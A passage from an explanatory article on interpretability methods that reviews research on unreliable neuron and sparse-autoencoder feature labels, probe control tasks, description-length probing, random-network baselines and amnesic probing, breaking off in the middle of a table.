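| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

About 1.9% of pairs are monotonic in all four corpora. If the order were random in each corpus, about 1.7% would be monotonic in any one of them, but only about one in 13 million would be monotonic in all four. So BERT does seem to have some global directions. The 1.9% also includes pairs where the token becomes more common along the neuron in one corpus and less common in another. About 1.6% of pairs go the same way in all four, as a global concept requires.

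Only 6% to 8% of the pairs that are monotonic in a given corpus are monotonic in all four, so finding a monotonic pair in one corpus is weak evidence that it will hold elsewhere. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a token with 100 occurrences has only about 20 per group, and noise can easily hide a real trend. The tokens that are monotonic for the most neurons are mainly grammatical, such as a quotation mark, "can" and "is", unlike the topics that annotators had read into the top-ten lists.

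Neuron 221's labels about songs, dates and taking things out of pockets can't describe a global concept. The study doesn't offer a better label, and there may be no short phrase that fits. It also covers only one model and mostly one layer, though the researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too. They represented each sentence by a single vector, so the results may not carry over to vectors for individual words.

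### One image neuron, two labels

Neuron labels also change with the dataset in image networks, where a fixed procedure assigns them and no annotator can imagine a pattern that isn't there. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They applied network dissection to it twice, once with the 19,733 images in the ADE20k dataset and once with the 10,103 images in Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, which Bau and colleagues had assembled for dissection.

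Of the 123 neurons the researchers labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels, not counting near-synonyms such as "plant" and "potted plant". Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Neuron 257's label changed from "tent" to "bus".

The label a neuron received from one dataset usually didn't fit it on the other dataset's images. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this because the neurons might be polysemantic. Neuron 239, for example, might respond to both pool tables and horses, with each label capturing only one of them. They scored each neuron on the label it had received from the other dataset, and the score was usually below 0.04, the cut-off that dissection uses for a match.

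Concept activation vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts, the researchers trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.1. For "rock" it was −0.02, although the two vectors had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.83 on their own datasets. The direction found for "rock" therefore depends on the dataset. The two vectors might still agree about which photographs contain rocks, because when many neurons vary together, quite different weights can produce nearly the same scores.

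Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what the images contain and how often. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers recommend probe datasets that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible because it ties the label to the inputs the network was built for, but it would not have given neuron 221 a consistent label. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, and the neuron's top sentences in the Wikipedia passages had nothing in common with those in the novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead recommend testing on several datasets, which would at least have shown that the neuron's label depends on the dataset.

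Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a separate doubt about explaining a network's predictions with the concepts a dataset has labels for. One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so it's hard to believe that the network first recognises these objects and then works out the room from them.

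### Are top-activating examples to blame?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that the BERT illusion has another cause, which is that the annotators only looked at the sentences with the highest activations. Such a list helps to estimate one quantity and tells us almost nothing about a second:

P(concept | high activation) = inputs with both ÷ inputs with high activation

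P(high activation | concept) = inputs with both ÷ inputs with the concept

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 sentences, and 1,000 of them are questions about what a song means. Neuron A has a high activation on 100 sentences, and 90 of them are song questions. The probability that a sentence is a song question, given a high activation, is 0.9, so someone reading the top sentences would confidently label the neuron "song meanings". But the other 910 song questions don't produce a high activation, so the probability of a high activation, given a song question, is only 0.09. Neuron B has a high activation on 20,000 sentences, including 950 of the song questions. A song question produces a high activation with probability 0.95, but less than 5% of the sentences with a high activation are song questions. Neuron A responds to some narrower kind of song question, or to something else that those 90 sentences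 share. Neuron B may respond to questions in general.

The two probabilities are linked by Bayes' rule:

P(high | concept) = P(concept | high) × P(high) ÷ P(concept).

For neuron A, this is 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.09. The two can therefore differ greatly only if high activations are much rarer or much more common than the concept. The threshold for "high" also matters. If only the top ten sentences of the Quora corpus count as high, no neuron can cover a concept that occurs a thousand times.

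Researchers often call these quantities precision and recall, but they disagree about which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction about the neuron, so they call the first one recall. Someone who treats the neuron as a detector of the concept would call it precision.

Researchers have long relied on the first quantity because a rater only has to judge a handful of inputs to measure it. To see what this can miss, Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 ways of scoring a label. In the missing-labels test, they start from the correct concept and randomly delete half of its positive labels, as if someone had described a neuron for cats as a neuron for black cats. In the extra-labels test, they randomly add positive labels until there are twice as many, as if someone had described it as a neuron for animals. A sensible score should fall in both tests, and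 they required it to fall for more than 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations.

P(concept | high activation) never fell in the extra-labels test, because every input that activates a cat neuron also contains an animal. P(high activation | concept) failed the missing-labels test because the inputs that keep the label still activate the neuron. Five scores passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of the two probabilities) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

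AUROC, a common metric in papers on probes, failed because it barely penalizes false positives when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label marks those 10 plus 10 others. Half of the inputs it marks are wrong, and its IoU is 0.5. Yet its AUROC as a predictor of the neuron is 0.9995, because the 10 mistakes are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive inputs. Accuracy has the same weakness. This is the usual situation, since many neurons and most SAE features are active on only a tiny share of inputs.

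Correlation passed both tests only if the researchers sampled the inputs evenly. It failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample came from the highest activations, as in the scoring procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced for GPT-2. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so it doesn't make a score trustworthy.

They are right that a top-ten list is weak evidence, and a count across the whole Quora dataset might have been enough to reject the song label without a second corpus. But I don't think this accounts for most of the illusion. The token test by Bolukbasi and colleagues used every sentence in each corpus, and most of the trends still didn't carry over. Network dissection uses IoU, which passes both sanity checks, and Ramaswamy and colleagues still got "pool table" from one dataset and "horse" from the other. A better score measures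 more accurately how well a label fits a given dataset, but not how well it fits inputs outside that dataset.

### Labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of these labels, sampled from the 0.6% with a correlation score of at least 0.8.

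They tested each label for two kinds of error. A false positive is an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron. To find these, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. A false negative is an input that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label. To find these, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the ambiguous ones.

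When an input fitted the label, the neuron was active 64% of the time. When the neuron was active, the input fitted the label 50% of the time. The mean F1 was 0.56, far above the 0 for labels paired with random neurons, but these labels were supposed to be the best ones. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled as detecting four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not to 2003. The test is strict in counting any activation above zero, however faint, so some of the false negatives could arguably be noise.

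Such labels could score 0.8 because the score was based on only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of the error showing up is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so within this top group it didn't help identify the more accurate labels.

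Some labels are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Someone has to decide this before testing the label, and the test result depends on that decision.

The researchers also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the output. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, on growing groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels had the highest scores. In most tasks, these groups changed the output no more than random groups of the same size did. Groups chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat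 better than random groups. They found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer.

The effects were much larger when the researchers ignored the labels and picked neurons by how strongly their activations correlated with the relevant words in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. So correlation with data helped find neurons that matter, as long as hundreds of them were changed together. GPT-4's one-line labels for individual neurons left out most of that information. However, the audit covers one old and fairly small model, and its labels came from an early version of the method.

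### Features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped that SAE features would be easier to label than neurons, because each feature is active on fewer, more similar inputs. Current labelling systems also use better language models, but some of the old errors remain. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating labels, describes a feature for line breaks that received a bad label because line breaks had been removed from the text used to write the labels. *FADE* also suggests that small errors may do more harm in larger SAEs, because a slightly wrong description can miss a narrower concept altogether.

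*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. One feature there had a label about third-person singular verbs, but text written to match the label didn't activate it. The feature responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* chose this case to show the advantage of its own rival labelling method, so the example is evidence that such errors exist, but not of how common they are.

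Labels can also be accurate but too general to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) looks at 722 features that people had labelled by hand. They used only 235 distinct labels, and gave 101 of the features the label "plural nouns".

If an SAE feature isn't active on an input that fits its label, the label may be wrong, or the feature may detect the concept unreliably. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these two possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that activated the feature. This share, which they call the feature's sensitivity, estimates P(activation | concept), with the concept defined by examples instead of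 words.

Most features did well. In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features the researchers tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Such a score is weaker evidence than it seems, since labels can score well even on untrained networks. Of the 1,347 features, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages weren't the cause, the researchers showed people 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature, without revealing where they came from. People rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

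The figure for the whole SAE is probably higher than 6%. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that needed a long context, which removed 79% of the features in this SAE and may have left the simpler ones. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. One known cause is absorption, in which a mathematics feature does not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead.

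*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) is perhaps the cleanest test of whether a label still holds when the dataset changes, because the meaning of the text stays fixed. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and a simple rule converts between them without loss. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The test used features that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". If these labels are right, the features should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian.

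| Version of the sentence | Features not active, layer 16 | Features not active, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the reworded English ones. Karne points out that this comparison is slightly biased against Serbian, because features were selected only if they were active on English and Russian. Comparing Serbian's two alphabets avoids this problem, since the language, wording and meaning are identical, and the features still missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne notes that the features failed more often on forms that are probably rarer in the model's training text. A reader couldn't learn this from a label like "Olympic athletes", which would matter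 if an auditor relied on a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model in several languages.

When a feature fails to activate, the model may still represent the meaning through another, more general feature. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence. The features were far from language-specific, since those active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase overlapped about three times as much as those active on unrelated sentences.

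Some labels do hold up on other data. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature linked to hallucination, here meaning claims that the documents given to the model don't support. Researchers derived the feature's label from a narrow dataset, and its top examples in the SAE's much broader training text also fitted the label. GPT-5 also used the label to predict the feature's activation on 24 held-out cases, with a correlation of 0.67. I find this encouraging but weak evidence, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85 with so few cases, and all of them came from the narrow dataset. The check on the training text again relied on top-activating examples.

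Newer evaluations make it harder for a bad label to pass. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives the ten passages that activate a feature most, along with passages from every quarter of its activation range. A different model then tries to separate active passages from inactive ones using the label, including in difficult cases where a similar feature is active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from the feature's direction instead of a list of examples, although it still uses activating passages to filter its reference labels.

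These methods could produce much better descriptions of what activates a feature. But a feature that predicts the sentiment of a review may be useless for steering the model towards a more positive tone, and the model may not use it to classify the review. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, calls for different tests of whether a feature predicts a property, whether it can steer the model, and whether the model uses it.

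## Probe results that untrained networks and arbitrary labels also give

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a small neural network as a probe for parts of speech in the language model ELMo. The probe tagged held-out words with 97.3% accuracy. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags, and it reached 92.8%. The 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech than it seems.

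A probe can score well because of what the network learned in training. It can also score well because of the words in the input, which even an untrained network passes on, because of what the probe itself learns, or because researchers searched many layers and directions for one that works. Researchers try to separate these sources by repeating the analysis with one of them removed.

### Why almost any labels fit in high dimensions

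A linear probe separates two classes if w·h + b is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. Write the labels as y = 1 and y = −1. The probe succeeds on n training examples if it solves the n equations

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ.

A probe on an activation with d numbers has d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for any labels. For example, a straight line can separate three corners of a square by label, whatever the labels are. It can't separate all four if opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, which is why a linear probe failed on the two random bits earlier.

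Suppose we train a linear probe on 1,000 examples from a layer with 4,096 numbers per token, a common width for models with about 8 billion parameters. The probe has to satisfy 1,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns, so it can fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, including one chosen by coin tosses. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that the layer represents what the labels describe. Each labeling also leaves 3,097 dimensions of freedom in the choice of w and b, so two directions with little in common can fit the same labels perfectly.

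Testing the probe on held-out examples solves this part of the problem. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, the training examples contain no information about the held-out labels, and the probe's expected accuracy on them is 50%. With 1,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be strong evidence of a real regularity.

A probe that scores well on held-out data may have found a regularity that the network did not learn. Held-out sentences share most of their words with the training sentences, so a probe that memorises one tag per word will do well on both. The two sets can also share a confound. The held-out score is also less trustworthy if the researcher used it to pick the best of many candidates. With 100 held-out examples and two equally common labels, useless directions score 50% on average with a standard deviation of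 5 points, and the best of 1,000 unrelated ones will score about 66%.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Take the 45 tags of the real task, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.
2. For each distinct word, draw one tag at random, with each tag about as likely as it is in the real data. "Cat" might become an adverb.
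3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a second probe, with the same design and settings, on these tags and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs in step 3, so a probe can succeed on held-out sentences by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Such a probe does no better than chance only on words that are missing from the training sentences. If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out sentences, and the control would be uninformative.

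| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags, so most of its capacity had only helped it to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it mostly didn't help. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on a control with arbitrary rules, such as attaching every "cat" to the last word of the sentence.

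Pimentel and colleagues object that such a control is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe only has to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control accuracy comes from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

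The second objection seems right. A random tag is a function of the word, and activations do encode the word, so a layer that makes words easy to recognise will lower the selectivity of any probe trained on it. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

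### Simple probes, large probes and description length

These results support the common advice to keep probes simple, because a linear probe has less capacity to learn the task by itself. But it can miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly. In the grammatical dependency task, the most accurate probe had two hidden layers even after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity.

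The larger part-of-speech probe also often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", whereas the corpus treats it as singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe itself combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in ELMo's activations. If so, an analyst would have been wrong to conclude from the probe's output that ELMo represents such words as plural proper nouns.

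Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing a probe size in advance by charging the probe for its complexity. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for every word in a corpus, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had her trained probe, she would need about

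−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, because a label costs little when the probe gives it a high probability. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message has to cover its cost too. The total is the description length.

One way to compute it, the online code, sends the labels in blocks without sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on them, which Alice uses to compress the next 0.1% and Bob uses to decode it. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue with growing blocks. The message is short if the probe learns quickly from few examples. The other way, the variational code, includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. For the 1,000 coin tosses, a linear probe would fit all the labels after training, but the online code would still need at least 1,000 bits on average, because earlier tosses don't help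 predict later ones.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Without a probe, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits to encode.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (each word without its context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

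At layer 0, accuracy makes the random tags look better encoded than the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence. Description length gives a more sensible order, because a probe must learn the random tags one word at a time, while real tags follow more general patterns. The lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, so a researcher's choice of probe matters less. The method measures how regular the relation between activations and labels is. That regularity could still come from the network's input, so the comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

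### Networks with random weights

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used real labels to compare trained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, with LSTMs whose weights were still random. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 finer labels for how a word can combine with its neighbours. As a further baseline that needs no network, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

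| Source of the prediction | Parts of speech, all probe data | Parts of speech, 1% of probe data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for the word | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained network, best layer | 93.8% | 79.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Trained language model, best layer | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

Word identity alone gives 89.9% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Using the activations of an untrained network adds about 4 points, presumably because they also depend on the neighbouring words, and training the network adds another 3, for a total of 96.9%. Reporting only the 96.9% would credit training with accuracy that is mostly available without it. But training's contribution grows from 3 points to 15 when the probe has only 1% of the data.

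Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that a probe with plenty of data can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Probes still tagged words more accurately from the trained networks' activations, even though those activations were less useful for memorising. This is good evidence that training had added grammatical information.

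Trained and untrained networks can give nearly the same probe accuracy but differ in selectivity. When Hewitt and Liang used a probe with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech, it scored 97.1% on an untrained version of ELMo and 97.0% on the second layer of the trained one, but selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the trained one. Someone who compared only the accuracies might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

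It may seem strange that random weights do so little damage. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random square matrix W, so that h = Wx. Such a matrix almost certainly has an inverse. If a linear probe with weights u works on x, then the weights w = (W⁻¹)ᵀu work just as well on h, because

w·h = u·(W⁻¹Wx) = u·x.

Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which can lose information or make it harder to read. These functions can't add information about the labels beyond what the input contains, by the data-processing inequality, but they can easily preserve most of it.

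### Readable features in random transformers

Automatic labels for SAE features can also score well when the language model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. A third version was the model before its first training step.

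Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE. It was then given a description and passages with some tokens highlighted, and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC of these judgments was about the same whether the weights were trained or random. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for the smallest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different vector every time it occurred. The AUROC then fell almost to chance.

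The features of the trained and random models differed more than their scores did. One feature from a model before training was active on the token "papers", whether the passage was about abrasive papers, student essays or a driver's documents. A feature from the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies. Heap and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew in later layers, while features of the random models mostly stayed active on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on many tokens and had accurate descriptions.

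A description such as "the word 'papers'" can be accurate, but an average score doesn't distinguish features that track a token from features that track a concept. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones.

Heap and colleagues also suggest two possible reasons why random models have readable features. The first is that the input is already sparse and a random layer preserves this. Suppose an input vector is a mixture x = Dz, where z is a long list of possible items, only a few of which are present. A random layer turns it into Wx = (WD)z, a different mixture of the same few items, and an SAE may be able to recover them from either. The second is that random layers may add sparsity. In toy experiments, random layers with a nonlinear function made their outputs look sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect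 matters more in transformers.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted these situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random weights. It averages the activations for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then tests whether they correlate with sentiment along principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Some of the correlations are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. When there is no real correlation, an average of one test in 20 still meets that threshold, so 600 such tests should produce about 30 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction, a standard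 remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. According to the paper, the correlations should disappear under such a correction.

The paper also collects earlier reports of methods that gave plausible explanations of random networks. They include probes and SAEs, but also saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter for a prediction, and even some methods that rely on interventions. A correction for the number of tests won't remove most of these. The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an explicit alternative. For a probe, the simplest version is:

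1. Train the probe on the real network and record its score.
2. Randomise the network's weights B times and train a new probe on each version.
3. Count how many random versions score at least as well as the real network, and call this number k.
4. Compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random versions and none as good as the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper reports three experiments of this kind:

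- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the 100 random versions.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random versions.
- **Geography in a small Pythia model.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end.

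BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random versions grew towards the later layers, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to confirm it. The geography result is more informative because it shows that most of the readable "map" is in the embeddings and that the later layers improve it modestly.

The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. It also asks researchers to state which question an explanation answers, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error, and to report their uncertainty. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Many of the better methods that someone might call for instead of more statistics, such as restricting a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies.

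### When a good score on a random network isn't an error

The analogy with the salmon is imperfect. The dead fish had no reaction to the photographs, so the correlations in its brain were noise. A random BERT receives the film review, and its activations carry much of the review's content, so a probe's finding that they contain information about sentiment is correct. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that SAEs may be describing the simple computation that a random network performs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns against concluding that the layers of BERT that fail its test lack information about parts of speech.

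The error comes when a researcher claims that the network learned or computed the property. Whether a baseline undermines a result therefore depends on the claim:

| Baseline | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples | The activations predict the labels beyond the examples that the probe fitted |
| Correction for the number of tests | The result is more than the luckiest of many attempts |
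| Most frequent tag for each word | The activations help beyond identifying the word |
| Control task | This kind of probe can't easily memorise a label for every word |
| Description length on real and random labels | The real labels follow a simpler pattern in the activations than random ones |
| Untrained network | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | The later layers added to what the embeddings already held |

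Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard check for probes, but the controls sometimes need to address shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain that difference, but another property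 that varies among activations at the same position could, such as the difficulty of the problem.

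## Information that can be read out but is not used

A network may not use a property even when a probe for it passes held-out tests, control tasks and comparisons with random networks. The toy network, for example, carried x2 but did not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) looked for such cases in language models by changing what the models had to learn. Their models judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

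To make tense useless for this task, the researchers built what they called a control dataset, keeping only those sentence pairs from a large dataset, MultiNLI, in which both main verbs are in the past tense. If every sentence has the same tense, tense can't help to tell a contradiction from a valid inference. A control dataset changes what the network learns from, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels that the probe learns. A second control dataset contained only singular subjects, and a third contained only singular objects. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

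They then probed both sets of models on sentences in which the property did vary. The words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences didn't occur in its test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. The table gives probe accuracy for one of the models, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions; guessing would score 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Data the model learned from | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
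|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Ordinary | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | Property held constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Ordinary | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Property held constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant barely changed how well a probe could read it. Using pretrained word vectors had a much larger effect. These vectors are learned earlier from a large text collection, so those for "walks" and "walked" can already differ before the model is trained on any sentence pairs. Without pretrained vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell by about 20 points, but it stayed above chance even for models whose task didn't require tense.

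The control datasets probably include some present-tense sentences by mistake, because the automatic rules that selected the sentences agree with the standard labels only 88% to 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with pairs of artificial strings made of the letters a and b, where the second string "follows" from the first if both start with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c doesn't affect the answer, but a probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained one. Probe accuracy was lower for smaller networks, although they solved the task about equally well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

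These experiments show that a property can be read out with 80% accuracy from a model whose task never required it. They don't show that the models ignore tense. A model trained only on the past tense might answer differently if someone changed its internal representation of tense, because nothing in its training taught it to ignore tense. The experiments also cover only LSTMs and a model that adds up word vectors.

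### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on BERT's last layer.
2. Project out the probe's direction w, replacing each activation h with h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and project out its direction too. Continue until a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
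4. Predict words from the changed activations and measure the accuracy.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions from the original activations.

In the three-number example from earlier, h = (2, −1, 0.5) has a score of 1.6 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projecting out this direction gives h′ = (1.04, −1, −0.78), which has a score of 0 on it. The first probe now gives every input the same output, but another probe may find the property along a different direction, so step 3 repeats the process. For a property with many labels, the probe has one direction per label, and each round removes all of them.

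The random control in step 5 is necessary because almost any damage to the activations will make BERT worse. Elazar and colleagues tested six grammatical properties. In the first version of the experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT started with an accuracy of 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
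|---|---|---|---|---|
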